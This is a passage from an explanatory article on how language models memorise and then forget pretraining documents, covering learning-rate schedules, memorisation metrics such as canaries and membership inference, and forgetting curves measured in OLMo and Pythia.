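# Forgetting of early pretraining data and the extra weight of late-stage data in language models

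## How a training run is ordered and how memory of a text is measured

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its developers set its billions of parameters, which are adjustable numbers, to random values, then adjust them gradually as the network processes trillions of words from web pages, books, code and scientific papers. Most of that text passes through the network once, in an order the developers fix, and much of what the model gains from any one text fades as training moves on to others. Near the end of a run, developers make the adjustments smaller and introduce a smaller, better-chosen set of texts. The same web page could therefore affect the finished model differently depending on whether it came up in the first week or the last. The size of that difference depends partly on what counts as remembering a text.

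### One web page and one update

Most web pages that a crawler collects never reach the training data. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a pool of web text in which filters for spam, repetition and language removed 84.6 percent of documents, leaving 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates reduced the pool to 9.7 billion. When the pipeline found near-copies of a page, it kept the one with the latest crawl date. Classifiers then sorted the remaining pages by topic and quality, and the developers upsampled the best, giving them a larger share of training than their natural share of the corpus. In one example, the lowest-rated 40 percent of pages drop out and the top 5 percent appear seven times.

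If the page survives, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, about 1,000 of them here. The tokenized pages are then shuffled. *ModernELECTRA* (2026), which describes a compact text encoder with an English corpus of about a trillion tokens, shuffled the storage files within each source, merged them, and shuffled the rows in two passes of a sliding window 500 files wide. It did this separately for three stages of training, with short documents mostly in the first and those above roughly 4,000 tokens mostly in the last. A page's length therefore largely determined its stage, and its position within that stage was random.

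Next the page has to fit a fixed input length. For *TF3-RO-50M* (2026), a small Romanian model, the developers joined all their texts end to end and cut the result into blocks of 2,048 tokens. This method, called packing, can put a page in the same block as unrelated texts or split it across two blocks. Some developers prevent the model from using text from one document when it processes another in the same block. In the long-context runs of *ArchSpace* (2026), a study of model architectures, each token could draw only on earlier tokens from its own document.

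A batch is the set of blocks that the model processes together before each update, and a step is one such update. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open models from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi. Four of them were trained for 1.1 million steps, each on a batch of 2,432 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or 19.9 million tokens in total. A page of 1,000 tokens is about one part in 20,000 of such a batch.

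During the step, the model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it. The log-likelihood of a text x is the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities:

log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁ … x_{T−1})

The loss is the same quantity with the sign reversed, usually as an average per token. A token that the model gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum, and a token at one percent adds 4.6. In its simplest form, which Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, use, the update is

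θ_new = θ_old − η · ∇L

where θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss on the batch, ∇L for the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and η for the learning rate, the number that sets how far each update moves the parameters. Real runs mostly use a more elaborate rule, AdamW, but the outline is the same. The page pulls the parameters slightly towards predicting it better, alongside everything else in its batch, and then the next batch arrives.

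One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. Lesci and colleagues describe a single epoch as standard for recent language models, but *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) reports four epochs over about 570 billion tokens of high-quality web text. Text can also repeat within an epoch. *Olmo 3*'s one epoch of 5.93 trillion tokens contains the deliberate repeats described above, and a popular passage may survive in several places on the web. In a single epoch, a model therefore usually reads an ordinary page once but a famous quotation many times.

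Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a large corpus. Its last, shorter phase, called mid-training, uses a curated mixture of data. *Olmo 3* was mid-trained on 100 billion tokens after 5.5 to 5.9 trillion tokens of earlier pretraining, and the largest *K2-Horizon* model on about 1.9 trillion after 15.1 trillion. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant through example conversations, preference training or reinforcement learning. The boundaries between these stages are loose. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that mid-training has no standard definition and uses the term for any phase between pretraining and post-training.

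### The learning rate over a run

Developers change the learning rate during a run according to a schedule. Nearly every schedule starts with a warmup, a short rise from near zero to the peak rate, because the first gradients are large enough to destabilize training. The warmup in the *K2-Horizon* runs above lasted 3,000 steps, less than 0.3 percent of the total. Schedules differ after the warmup.

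A cosine schedule follows half a wave down from the peak to a floor, often 10 percent of the peak. As *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) writes it, with t the steps since warmup and T their total number,

η(t) = η_min + ½ (η_max − η_min)(1 + cos(πt/T))

Linear decay to zero lowers the learning rate in a straight line. Step decay holds the rate flat and then drops it abruptly; *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) uses a version that falls to about 32 percent of the peak after 80 percent of the run and to 10 percent after 90 percent. Warmup-stable-decay (WSD) keeps the rate at its peak for most of the run and lowers it near the end. The table compares the calculated learning rates as percentages of the peak, leaving out the warmup.

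| Schedule | Halfway | At 75% of the run | At 85% | At 95% | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, down to 10% | 55 | 23 | 15 | 11 | 10 |
| Linear decay to zero | 50 | 25 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Step decay | 100 | 100 | 32 | 10 | 10 |
| WSD, linear to zero over the last 20% | 100 | 100 | 75 | 25 | 0 |

With a peak learning rate of 0.0003, a page at the 95 percent mark is trained at a rate of 0.000075 under this WSD schedule and 0.000015 under linear decay. In all four cases, a very late page arrives when the learning rate is low, but it also has the fewest later updates to weaken its trace. These effects oppose each other, and which one is stronger depends largely on the shape of the schedule.

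Cosine was long the usual choice. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) reports that mainstream large runs have recently adopted WSD, because the decay can start at any point and the developers need not fix the length of the run beforehand. *Olmo 3* still used cosine. Some developers leave the decay out of pretraining altogether, which *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls warmup-stable-only. *K2-Horizon* comes close to this, since all but the smallest model finished pretraining at the peak rate. The developers averaged the last few saved copies of the parameters, which works somewhat like a decay. They did not lower the rate until the first stage of mid-training, when they reduced it linearly to 10 percent of its peak.

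### Two things called annealing

Much of the literature calls the end of a training run "annealing", a word that can refer to the learning rate, the data mixture, or both. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the predecessor of Olmo 3, "learning rate annealing" means that the learning rate falls linearly to zero. *Loop the Loopies!* uses the word for a data mixture of 1.26 trillion tokens of code, mathematics, synthetic text and instruction-style examples. In *Trillion 7B Technical Report* (2025), the annealing phase begins when the learning rate starts to fall, and the data changes at the same time. The survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* by Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025) applies the word to both data and learning rate, and *ReMiT* (2026) treats "annealing" and "mid-training" as names for a single phase with both features.

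The double meaning matters because the two changes have different effects. When a model improves during such a phase, the cause may be the better data, the smaller updates, or the combination. Below, "learning-rate decay" means the planned lowering of the learning rate, and "mid-training" means the late phase on curated data. One can occur without the other. In the later stages of *K2-Horizon*'s mid-training, the model continued to train on curated data while the learning rate stayed at its minimum.

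### Ways of testing for memory

The most literal test is verbatim extraction, in which a tester gives the model the opening of a training text, often 50 tokens, and checks whether it continues word for word. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) calls this "discoverable" memorization and distinguishes it from "extractable" memorization, where any prompt that brings out the text counts. Short matches can mislead, because a good model can guess a predictable phrase that it never saw. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia passages from its training data and on passages from articles newer than its training cutoff. With ten-token continuations, the model reproduced 7.5 percent of the training passages and about 1.8 percent of the newer ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memory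 was what the test would find even on unseen text. With 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 percent.

Membership inference is a less demanding test, in which the tester only tries to tell whether a text was in the training data, typically from the model's loss on it. A low loss alone is weak evidence, because some texts are easy to predict whether or not the model trained on them. Stronger versions compare the model with reference models, some trained on the text and some not.

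Natural texts have a further drawback, which is that nobody knows exactly how surprising they ought to be. A canary gets round this. It is an artificial text with a random secret in it, which the tester plants in the training data. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, planted the sentence "The random number is 281265017" and then ranked it against the same sentence with every other possible number. It came first, about fifteen times as probable as the runner-up, which differed from it by one digit. Their measure, exposure, turns the rank into bits:

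exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

*Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study of models in post-training, used four-digit codes, so there were 10,000 candidates. A code at rank 1 has the maximum exposure of 13.29, and one at rank 100 has 6.64. Exposure can detect a slight preference for a code long before the model would write it out, and even rank 1 does not guarantee that it will. The measure can also depend on how often other canaries appear in the run. Canaries that appeared twice looked unmemorized when every canary in the run appeared twice, but showed clear exposure when others in the same run appeared up to 64 times.

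Counterfactual memorization comes closest to what people usually mean by the effect of a text: how much better the model predicts it than it would have done without training on it. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) introduced the measure for language models in order to set aside common knowledge, which a model would pick up anyway. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates the definition as a difference of two averages:

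mem(x) = average score on x of models trained with x − average score on x of models trained without x

Training all those models is expensive. Lesci and colleagues instead use a single run and estimate how the model would have scored a batch without training on it, by comparing the batch with texts that the model never trains on. Suppose the average log-likelihood per token of one batch rises from −2.60 just before the model trains on it to −2.30 at the end of the run, while that of comparable held-out texts rises from −2.60 to −2.35. General improvement accounts for 0.25 of the batch's gain, and memory of the batch accounts for the other 0.05. They call the effect instantaneous right after the training step, persistent at any later point and residual at the end of training. The method assumes that both groups would have improved by the same amount if the model had not trained on the batch,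 and it gives averages for batches rather than figures for single documents.

Finally, a tester can check for facts or behavior learned from the text instead of its wording. The tester can ask a newly worded question whose answer only the text supplied, or check whether the model now recommends or refuses something the text described. These tests also need a comparison model, because the model may have learned the same thing from other texts.

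Membership tests and extraction tests can disagree about the same text. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained a model of 140 million parameters for one epoch on about 7 million texts, a random half of a larger pool. They then picked the 1,000 texts that their membership test ranked as most likely to have been in the training half. Of these, 713 had been, compared with about 500 expected by chance. They then tried to extract the 713 from their first 50 tokens. Even for the easiest text, an attacker would need some 230,000 attempts to have a 90 percent chance of seeing the next 50 tokens. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) argues that successful extraction shows a text was in the training data, but that a text can be in the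 training data and still resist extraction. A model's failure to recite a text is therefore weak evidence that the text had no effect on the model.

### Forgetting a document and forgetting a task

The older literature on forgetting is mostly about the loss of whole tasks rather than individual documents. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed that a neural network trained on one task and then another could lose the first almost entirely. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and its usual sign is a collapse in accuracy on a whole kind of problem after the training data change.

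Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting During Deep Neural Network Learning*, asked whether networks also forget single examples when the task stays the same. They defined a forgetting event as a network misclassifying an example it had previously classified correctly. Among images of handwritten digits, 91.7 percent were never forgotten once learned in any of five runs. Among small color photographs, a harder set, the figure was 31.3 percent, and odd or mislabeled pictures were the most easily forgotten.

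*Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) defines forgetting in language models in terms of privacy. A model has forgotten an example if, a given number of steps after the example was last used, an attack such as membership inference succeeds no more often than some chosen rate. The paper points out that a model may get worse at a whole subject while still carrying detectable traces of particular texts about it, or stay good at the subject after those traces are gone. For example, a model could answer questions about beekeeping without retaining any trace of a given beekeeper's page.

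Developers counter the first kind of forgetting with replay, which means mixing general pretraining data back into a later phase that uses special data, so that broad abilities do not decay. Replay helps a model remember a particular page only if the mix includes that page or something very like it.

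## What a model gains from one reading of a text, and how fast it fades

When a model trains on a document once, it becomes slightly better at predicting that document. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured this gain in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They re-ran the mid-training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They started from the same saved model as the Allen Institute's own run and used the same 50 billion tokens in the same order, but they replaced 0.2 percent of the text blocks with documents they chose. Most of these documents were scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They paired documents of similar length and difficulty and randomly chose one from each pair for the model to read. They then compared their model with the institute's released model, which had read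 none of the paired documents.

In 4,832 of the pairs, the chosen document was new to the model and appeared once. By the end of mid-training, its log-likelihood had risen on average by 0.0221 per token more than its partner's, which makes each token about 2.2 percent more probable. The document the model had read gained more in 85.4 percent of pairs. The average effect is clear, but it rarely shows in a single document because scores vary so much between documents. A membership test that wrongly flagged 1 percent of the unread documents correctly flagged only 3.8 percent of the read ones.

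Training on 60.8 million tokens of papers made other papers, which the model never read, easier for it to predict by 0.0421 per token. Reading a given paper added only 0.0232 to that gain. The gain from reading also depended partly on the exact form of the text. In a small exploratory test, the model read papers in the typesetting language LaTeX, and the gain was about a third as large on versions of the same papers extracted from PDF files.

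These figures describe the end of mid-training, by which time much of the original effect had gone.

### The first measurements of fading

Jagielski and colleagues define forgetting as the failure of a privacy attack. To measure it, they train two models on data that differ only in a set of planted examples. They then continue training both on ordinary data and repeat the attack as training proceeds.

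The researchers planted examples using two designs. In INJECT, the model trains on ordinary data up to a chosen step, then on the planted examples, then on ordinary data again. This suits a large training set that the model reads once. In POISON, the planted examples are mixed into the training data from the start and removed after a set number of steps, much as a developer stops using the pretraining data when fine-tuning a model on something else.

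The POISON test on a speech recognition model used invented utterances, called canaries, some of which were repeated 20 times. The repeated canaries had an exposure of 14.0 when they were removed from the training data at step 50,000. It fell to 5.6 within 10,000 steps. Exposure is measured in bits, so this drop made the canaries more than 300 times harder to guess. After another 40,000 steps their exposure was roughly 2, barely above that of canaries the model had never been trained on.

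For text, they trained a language model of 110 million parameters for one epoch and injected a single batch of 4,096 sequences, which included 256 canaries made of random tokens, each repeated between 1 and 100 times. The canaries' exposure rose to about 2 and returned to the guessing level of 1 within 10,000 steps, regardless of the number of repeats. Both the peak and the model were small, so the result shows that traces fade in a language model but doesn't give a rate that would apply to a large one.

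The most detailed results come from an image classifier. For images repeated ten times, the precision of the membership attack took about 20,000 steps to fall below 70 percent. For images planted once, it was already lower than that 200 steps after planting. The classifier forgot easy images faster than hard ones, on which even a fully trained model has a high loss. Model size, momentum and the overall learning rate had little effect.

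A sudden change in the learning rate did affect how fast the classifier forgot. The rate was cut to a tenth at epoch 60, and the classifier forgot images planted just before the cut much more slowly than images planted just after it. An update made before the cut moves the parameters ten times as far as the updates that follow, so the later updates take longer to undo it.

How fast the model seemed to forget also depended on the test. After 20,000 steps, accuracy on the images repeated ten times had leveled off, as if the model had forgotten them, but the membership attack was still about 70 percent precise.

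### Invented facts in OLMo

Random canaries reveal little about how a model learns facts from ordinary prose, so Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) planted invented facts in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* GPT-4 wrote 120 passages about fictional subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. Each passage came with 15 probes (1,800 in total), which were sentences missing a short final phrase. Five of the 15 repeated a sentence from the passage word for word, five reworded it, and five required combining facts from several sentences. The score on a probe was the log probability that the model being trained assigned to the missing phrase.

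The experimenters then resumed pretraining OLMo, an earlier family of open models from the Allen Institute, from copies saved after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. They used versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters and kept the original data order. Each training step covered about 4.2 million tokens. Forty of the passages appeared ten times, 100 steps apart. Another forty appeared on the same schedule but in new wording each time, and the last forty appeared once. After the first 1,000 steps, training continued for 1,500 more without the passages.

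A passage does not have its full effect at once. AdamW blends the gradient from each batch with those from recent steps, a feature called momentum, so the pull of a passage continues to reach the parameters for a while. After 50 steps only about half a percent of its contribution to the momentum remains. Chang and colleagues accordingly looked for the highest score within 50 steps of a reading and called that point the local acquisition maximum. It is the "peak" in the two measures they defined. Effectivity is the immediate gain from the i-th reading:

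E(q, i) = ℓ(q at the peak after reading i) − ℓ(q just before reading i)

where ℓ(q) is the log probability of the missing phrase in probe q. Retainability is the fraction of the total gain that is left t steps after the last peak:

R(q, t) = [ℓ(q, t steps after the last peak) − ℓ(q before the first reading)] / [ℓ(q at the last peak) − ℓ(q before the first reading)]

Suppose a phrase starts at −6.0, rises to −4.0 after the tenth reading and later falls to −5.5. The model has kept 0.5 of the 2.0 it gained, so retainability is 0.25.

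Every reading produced a jump followed by a decline. The jump was largest on the word-for-word probes and smallest on those that combined facts. It was larger in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the smaller one, but it did not grow with earlier training. A model that had read 1.5 trillion tokens learned no more from a new passage than one that had read 170 billion. This was also true when all three copies trained at one constant learning rate.

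Plotted against the logarithm of the number of steps, retainability fell in nearly a straight line:

R(t₂) − R(t₁) = −a · log₁₀(t₂/t₁)

Each tenfold increase in the number of steps therefore removes the same fraction a of the original gain. Because the score is a logarithm, the probability of the phrase falls as a power of the number of steps, which is why this kind of forgetting is said to follow a "power law". For the 7-billion-parameter model at 500 billion tokens, with passages repeated word for word, a was 0.25 on both the verbatim and the reworded probes and 0.20 on those that combined facts. The knowledge tested by the combined-fact probes was the hardest to acquire, but it faded most slowly.

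### A decay worked through

The fitted line reaches zero at about 105 billion tokens for the verbatim probes in that experiment. At 4.2 million tokens a step, this is about 25,000 steps, so

R(t) = 0.25 · log₁₀(25,000 / t)

The last column of the table shows the effect on a phrase whose probability the ten readings had multiplied by 2.7, a gain of 1 in log probability.

| Steps since the last peak | Tokens read since | Share of the gain left | Probability compared with before the first reading |
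|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42 million | 85% | 2.3 times |
| 100 | 420 million | 60% | 1.8 times |
| 1,000 | 4.2 billion | 35% | 1.4 times |
| 10,000 | 42 billion | 10% | 1.1 times |
| 25,000 | 105 billion | 0% | the same |

The model loses almost two thirds of the gain in the first 1,000 steps and the rest over the next 24,000. The lower rows are less reliable than the upper ones because Chang and colleagues followed the passages for only about 1,500 steps after the last reading and extrapolated from there with a straight line. That line has to reach zero eventually, but the actual gain could level off above it.

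Models forget more slowly when the learning rate is lower. At the 1.5-trillion-token checkpoint, where OLMo's schedule had more than halved the rate, the slope for verbatim probes was 0.20 instead of 0.25, and the point at which the gain was projected to reach zero moved out to about 390 billion tokens. When Chang and colleagues gave all three checkpoints the same learning rate, the later one no longer forgot passages more slowly than the others. The slower forgetting therefore came from the smaller updates, not from the model's longer training.

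### Copies, wording and batch size

Extra copies make a text last longer mainly by increasing the initial gain. On the line above, a gain of 0.2 falls below 0.05 after 2,500 steps, while a gain of 2 takes about 20,000 steps, although both lose the same fraction over any given interval. This would explain why repeated images faded slowly in the experiments of Jagielski and colleagues, who measured how long an attack's success took to fall to a fixed level.

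The initial gain rises almost in proportion to the number of copies. Banaei and colleagues scattered between 1 and 32 copies of scientific papers through mid-training and measured the gain per token at the end. It was 0.023 for one copy, 0.040 for two, 0.080 for four, 0.159 for eight, 0.328 for sixteen and 0.726 for thirty-two, with no sign of leveling off. Somewhere between four and eight copies, the membership test went from detecting a few of the papers to detecting most of them.

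It is less clear whether the copies should be identical. In the main experiment of Chang and colleagues, ten identical copies produced a larger immediate jump than ten rewordings, even on reworded probes, but most of this advantage had disappeared by the end of the measurements. They concluded that models forget duplicated text faster, which they suggested is one reason why removing duplicates from training data helps. Their tables only partly support this conclusion. The slopes for the 7-billion-parameter model mostly agree with it (on verbatim probes at 500 billion tokens, 0.25 for identical copies against 0.21 for rewordings). But the smaller model's slopes at the same stage show the opposite (0.24 against 0.26), and the difference largely disappears in the runs with small batches.

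Rewording more clearly helps a model use the information. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models on text with planted biographies of invented people. Given only a person's name, their 8-billion-parameter model recalled the person's details more accurately after training on many paraphrases of the biography than after training on the same number of exact copies.

Batch size also affects how long a model retains a passage. Chang and colleagues repeated their experiment with batches of 128 sequences instead of 2,048. Each passage made up a larger part of its batch and produced a bigger gain, but the point at which the gain on verbatim probes was projected to reach zero fell from 105 billion tokens to 2.8 billion. Much of this 37-fold difference arises because each step of the smaller run covers a sixteenth as many tokens. Measured in steps, the projected point fell from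 about 25,000 to about 11,000. Tokens are the relevant unit for how much more text a model can read before it loses a passage, and by that measure large batches help considerably.

Chang and colleagues hypothesize that if a rare fact reappears before the gain from its last appearance has faded, the gains build up until the model can state it. If the interval between appearances is longer than a "learnability threshold", each gain would be gone before the next arrives, and no amount of further training at the same frequency would teach the fact. The hypothesis depends on the extrapolated point at which a gain reaches zero, but it is at least consistent with the common observation that models know popular subjects much better than obscure ones.

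In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) controlled the balance between learning and forgetting for a set of invented facts. Every 1,000 steps, a program checked how probable the facts were under the model and raised or lowered their frequency in the upcoming data. This kept the probability close to a rising target through a run of 210 billion tokens. At the end, the model answered 25 percent of questions about the facts correctly.

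### Why unrelated text erases a trace

Nothing in later training aims to remove an earlier document. Jagielski and colleagues showed how it can happen anyway with a problem simple enough to solve exactly, in which the "model" is a running guess at the average of some data. At each step the guess θ moves towards a newly drawn example x:

θ_new = θ_old − 2η(θ_old − x) = (1 − 2η)θ_old + 2ηx

Two copies of the model start from the same guess. One takes a single training step on an example v, and the other takes a single step on its opposite, −v. Both then train on random draws from a normal distribution. The analysis measures how well an observer can still tell, after k of these later steps, which copy trained on which example.

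The copies become harder for the observer to tell apart for two reasons. The gap between them, which is 4ηv at the start, shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2η at every step, and the random draws add scatter to each copy, which builds up. If η = 0.1 and the example v is three standard deviations from the mean, the gap starts at 1.2 standard deviations, with no scatter. Ten steps later the gap is 0.13 and the typical scatter of each copy is 0.33, so the effect of v is smaller than the effect of chance.

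The theorem puts a ceiling on what the observer can tell. It uses the Rényi divergence, a measure of how distinguishable two probability distributions are, which comes in different orders α. For any learning rate η between 0 and ½, after k steps

divergence ≤ (2α/k) · vᵀΣ⁻¹v

Here Σ describes the spread of the data, and vᵀΣ⁻¹v is large when v is unusual relative to that spread. Doubling the number of later steps halves the ceiling. The ceiling is higher for an unusual example than for a typical one, which agrees with the experiments, where hard images faded more slowly.

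The argument needs randomness that the observer cannot see. If the observer knew every later example and its order, that randomness would hide nothing. *Privacy Amplification by Iteration* (2018), by Vitaly Feldman and colleagues, used a similar idea earlier. According to Jagielski and colleagues, it studied training in which the developer deliberately adds noise to every update, and it proved tighter limits on leakage for examples used earlier than for examples used later. The newer theorem replaces the deliberate noise with the randomness of drawing the data.

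For language models, the theorem explains the direction of the effect better than its speed. The ceiling has to hold even for tiny learning rates, so it is loose at ordinary ones. In the example above, the ceiling is 1.8α, while the actual divergence is about 0.08α. The gap in the toy problem also shrinks by the same proportion at each step, whereas the gains in OLMo faded quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

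In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) found evidence that new data causes forgetting. They added questions from standard tests to the training data of a 124-million-parameter model, some of them 144 times. After training on about 12.5 billion tokens of fresh text, the model did no better on those questions than on ones it hadn't been trained on. When it instead trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, its advantage on the added questions shrank but leveled off above zero.

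Later text can also make forgotten information extractable again. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) tracked which email addresses a tester could extract from models at different points in training. Models lost some addresses and picked up others throughout training, and some of the lost ones became extractable again when later text shared short sequences of tokens with them.

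### How far the older rates hold in newer and larger models

Experiments since 2024 confirm the general course of the decline. Bordt and Pawelczyk retrained OLMo 2 1B from scratch and replaced whole batches at nine points of the run. The model's loss on a replacement batch was lowest about 25 steps after training on it, presumably because of momentum. The loss then climbed back to the level of a model that had never read the batch, faster and more smoothly than in an earlier experiment of the same design. Bordt and Pawelczyk attribute the smoothness to OLMo 2's stable training and suspect that model size and batch size both affect how fast the loss climbs.

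The mid-training experiment can be compared directly with the line that Chang and colleagues fitted. Banaei and colleagues scored their documents every 1,000 steps, so on average their first score came 495 steps after a reading, when the true peak had already passed. The table compares the share of that first score that remained later with the share that the older lines imply. The implied shares are calculated for the middle of each interval and measured from the same delayed start.

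| Steps since the reading | Measured in OLMo 2 1B | Implied by the line for OLMo 7B | Implied by the line for OLMo 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000–2,000 | 68% | 72% | 62% |
| 4,000–6,000 | 39% | 41% | 22% |
| 12,000–16,000 | 19% | 15% | 0% |

The agreement with the 7-billion-parameter line is remarkably close, given that one experiment used ten readings of invented passages and the other a single reading of mostly real documents. Some of it must be luck, because the newer model is the size of the smaller OLMo, whose line falls too fast to match. A likely reason for the mismatch is that the learning rate was falling to zero in mid-training, so each later update caused less forgetting than it would have at a constant rate. If the older lines are right about the first few hundred steps, more than half of the true peak gain had faded before Banaei and colleagues took their first score, so the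 percentages of the original gain would be less than half of those in the table.

The larger model forgets more slowly in each of the following comparisons, but they disagree on how much. Bordt and colleagues added questions from four standard tests to the training data of OLMo's 1- and 7-billion-parameter models, four times each. In the larger model this raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on average, and 25,000 further steps removed 87 percent of the increase. That left about 2 points on two of the tests and no measurable gain on the other two. The larger model needed 5.9 times as many tokens as the smaller one to forget as much, which matches the ratio of their parameter counts. The zero points that Chang and colleagues projected for verbatim probes differ between the same two sizes by a factor of 2.6 when the passages were exact copies, and by about 18 when they were rewordings.

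In *Hubble*, Wei and colleagues trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on data with planted texts that appeared between 1 and 256 times. The larger model remembered texts after fewer copies, and with 16 copies of a biography in 100 billion tokens of training, it could pick out a missing personal detail almost perfectly when given the rest. The same number of copies had a weaker effect in a run of 500 billion tokens. For some test questions, a single copy in 100 billion tokens was enough to raise accuracy. They tracked forgetting over time only in the 1-billion-parameter models, where memory of the planted texts declined once the copies stopped.

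Leading models are far larger than any of these, so how long they retain a gain depends heavily on how the zero point grows with model size. Suppose a model has 100 times the parameters of OLMo 7B. If the zero point grows in proportion to the parameters, as the results of Bordt and colleagues suggest, a gain that lasted 105 billion tokens in OLMo would last about 10 trillion in the larger model, which is comparable to a whole pretraining run. If the zero point grows only as fast as in the exact-copy experiments of Chang and colleagues, the gain would last a little over 1 trillion tokens, and most of what the model read early on would still have time to fade.

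## Whether text read late is remembered better over a whole run

If a model gradually forgets each text as training continues, it should remember text from the last week of training better than text from the first. Forgetting curves suggest this, but most cover only a few thousand steps. Over a whole run, the learning rate also changes, and the model may learn less from late text in the first place. An early large study found no difference between early and late text, but a second study of the same models did.

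### Counting the sequences a model can recite

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released *Pythia*, a family of open models for studying questions of this kind. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and were all trained on text from the Pile, a collection of English text, in the same order. The researchers trained each size twice, for about 300 billion tokens each time, once on the full Pile and once on a version without near-duplicates. They saved a copy of the parameters every 1,000 steps, or 2.1 billion tokens.

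The researchers predicted that the models would memorize late text more. Several of them thought of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind these models, as adding new information to its internal representation and then reworking the whole representation to improve it. Late text would be reworked less, so more of its exact wording should survive.

For the test, they prompted the model with the first 32 tokens of every training sequence and counted the sequence as memorized if the model produced the next 32 exactly. They divided the sequences, in training order, into batches of 512 and counted the memorized ones in each. If memorized sequences turn up at random, at a constant average rate of λ per batch, the share of batches with exactly k of them follows the Poisson distribution:

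P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

With an average of five, for example, about 18 percent of batches would contain exactly five memorized sequences and about 2 percent would contain ten. Biderman and colleagues plotted the counts for the 12-billion-parameter model against the best-fitting distribution of this type, and the fit was very close on both versions of the Pile. They concluded that order has little effect on memorization, so moving a text to the beginning or end of the run cannot keep a model from memorizing it. They still advised placing sensitive text first, because the developer could then notice early that the model was memorizing it.

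The paper's argument rests on the close fit, which is weaker evidence than it looks because the plot pools all the batches and discards their order. Suppose the average rose steadily from four memorized sequences per batch at the start of training to six at the end. Text at the end would then be 50 percent more likely to be memorized than text at the start, but the variance of the pooled counts would be 5.33 instead of 5, and the plot would look almost the same as it would with no trend. The run contains about 286,000 batches of this size, so comparing early counts directly with late ones would easily reveal such a trend.

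The measure is also coarse, because few texts reach an exact match of 32 tokens after one reading. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), an essay on the scientific study of training, cites later experiments in which a model needed substantial repetition to memorize text verbatim. Many apparent exceptions were texts with a template or a common pattern that a model could reconstruct. If a passage occurs in fifty places in the Pile, the position of any one copy hardly matters, because a model that can reproduce one copy can reproduce them all. Removing near-duplicate documents only partly solves this, since different documents can still share a passage.

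### The same models measured by likelihood

Lesci and colleagues re-examined the Pythia models with a finer measure, the log-likelihood of each sequence. Econometricians call their method, which subtracts the gain on held-out text from the gain on a batch, difference-in-differences:

τ(g, c) = [Y_c(g) − Y_{g−1}(g)] − [Y_c(∞) − Y_{g−1}(∞)]

Here Y_c(g) is the average log-likelihood, at checkpoint c, of the sequences that the model reads at step g. The symbol ∞ marks the held-out sequences. The table gives an invented example, with scores per token.

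| | Just before reading | Just after | Much later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | −2.50 | −2.44 | −2.38 |
| Held-out text | −2.60 | −2.60 | −2.50 |
| Estimated memory of the batch | | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The batch already had an advantage of 0.10 before the model read it, perhaps because its texts were easier. Comparing the two groups only at the later point would include that advantage and put the effect at 0.12. The training and held-out texts could differ in difficulty for the models Lesci and colleagues used, because the developers had removed near-duplicates from the training set but not from the held-out set.

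Using each batch as its own baseline also reduces noise. If the scores of n sequences have variance σ², their average has variance σ²/n. The change in that average between two checkpoints has variance 2(1 − ρ)σ²/n, where ρ is the correlation between a sequence's two scores. Texts that are hard at one checkpoint tend to be hard at the other, so ρ is high. If ρ is 0.95, the variance of the change is a tenth of the variance of a single average.

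Lesci and colleagues sampled 100 sequences from each block of 1,000 steps, about 14,300 in all, because scoring the whole Pile at every checkpoint would have taken too much compute. They also added 2,000 held-out sequences. They reported results for six model sizes and left out the 2.8-billion-parameter model because its checkpoints might not match the recorded data order.

The models finish their first pass through the deduplicated Pile after about 95,000 of the 143,000 steps and then start a second. The main results cover only the first pass. On a cosine schedule that ends at 10 percent of the peak, the learning rate would still be about a third of the peak at the end of that pass, so these results leave out the lowest learning rates of the run.

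Text read early in training had a stronger instantaneous effect than text read later, and the effect roughly followed the learning rate. "Instantaneous" is only approximate here. Checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, so the first score came, on average, about 500 steps after the model read the text.

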